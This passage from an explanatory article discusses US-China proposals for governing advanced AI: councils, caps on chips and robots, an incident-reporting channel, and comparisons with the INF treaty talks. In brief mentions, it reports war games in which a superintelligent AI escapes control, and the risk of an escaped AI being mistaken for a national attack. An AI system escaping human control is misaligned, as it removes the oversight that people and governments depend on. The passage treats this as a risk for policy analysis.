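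Countries outside the pair might see the arrangement as a cartel. Under Plan A they would join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and in return they would get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth. Scher and colleagues would similarly start with an executive council of the United States and China, which could add members later. They argue that a small council can change the rules quickly, and they would allow sanctions against states that refused to cooperate. Two countries might be enough to control advanced chips, because they have so much influence over the few companies that make them, but they have less control over robots. Japan, Germany and South Korea all have large robot industries, and Japanese companies make many of the world's precision reducers. A cap that left these countries out would miss much of the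 industry, so they could demand a real vote.

Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. The team has also run about 100 war games, and in a fair number of them the American and Chinese players agreed to a drastic shutdown, usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. Players don't have to face voters or generals, so the games are weak evidence that governments would agree to a shutdown, but they do suggest that governments might act too late.

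### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November. The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other, but neither the channel nor the dialogue limits chips or robots, or gives anyone the right to inspect a factory.

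American and Soviet negotiators opened their talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981. The Soviet side walked out two years later, talks resumed in 1985, and the treaty was signed in December 1987. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be about 64 times as many at the end of a six-year negotiation as at the start.
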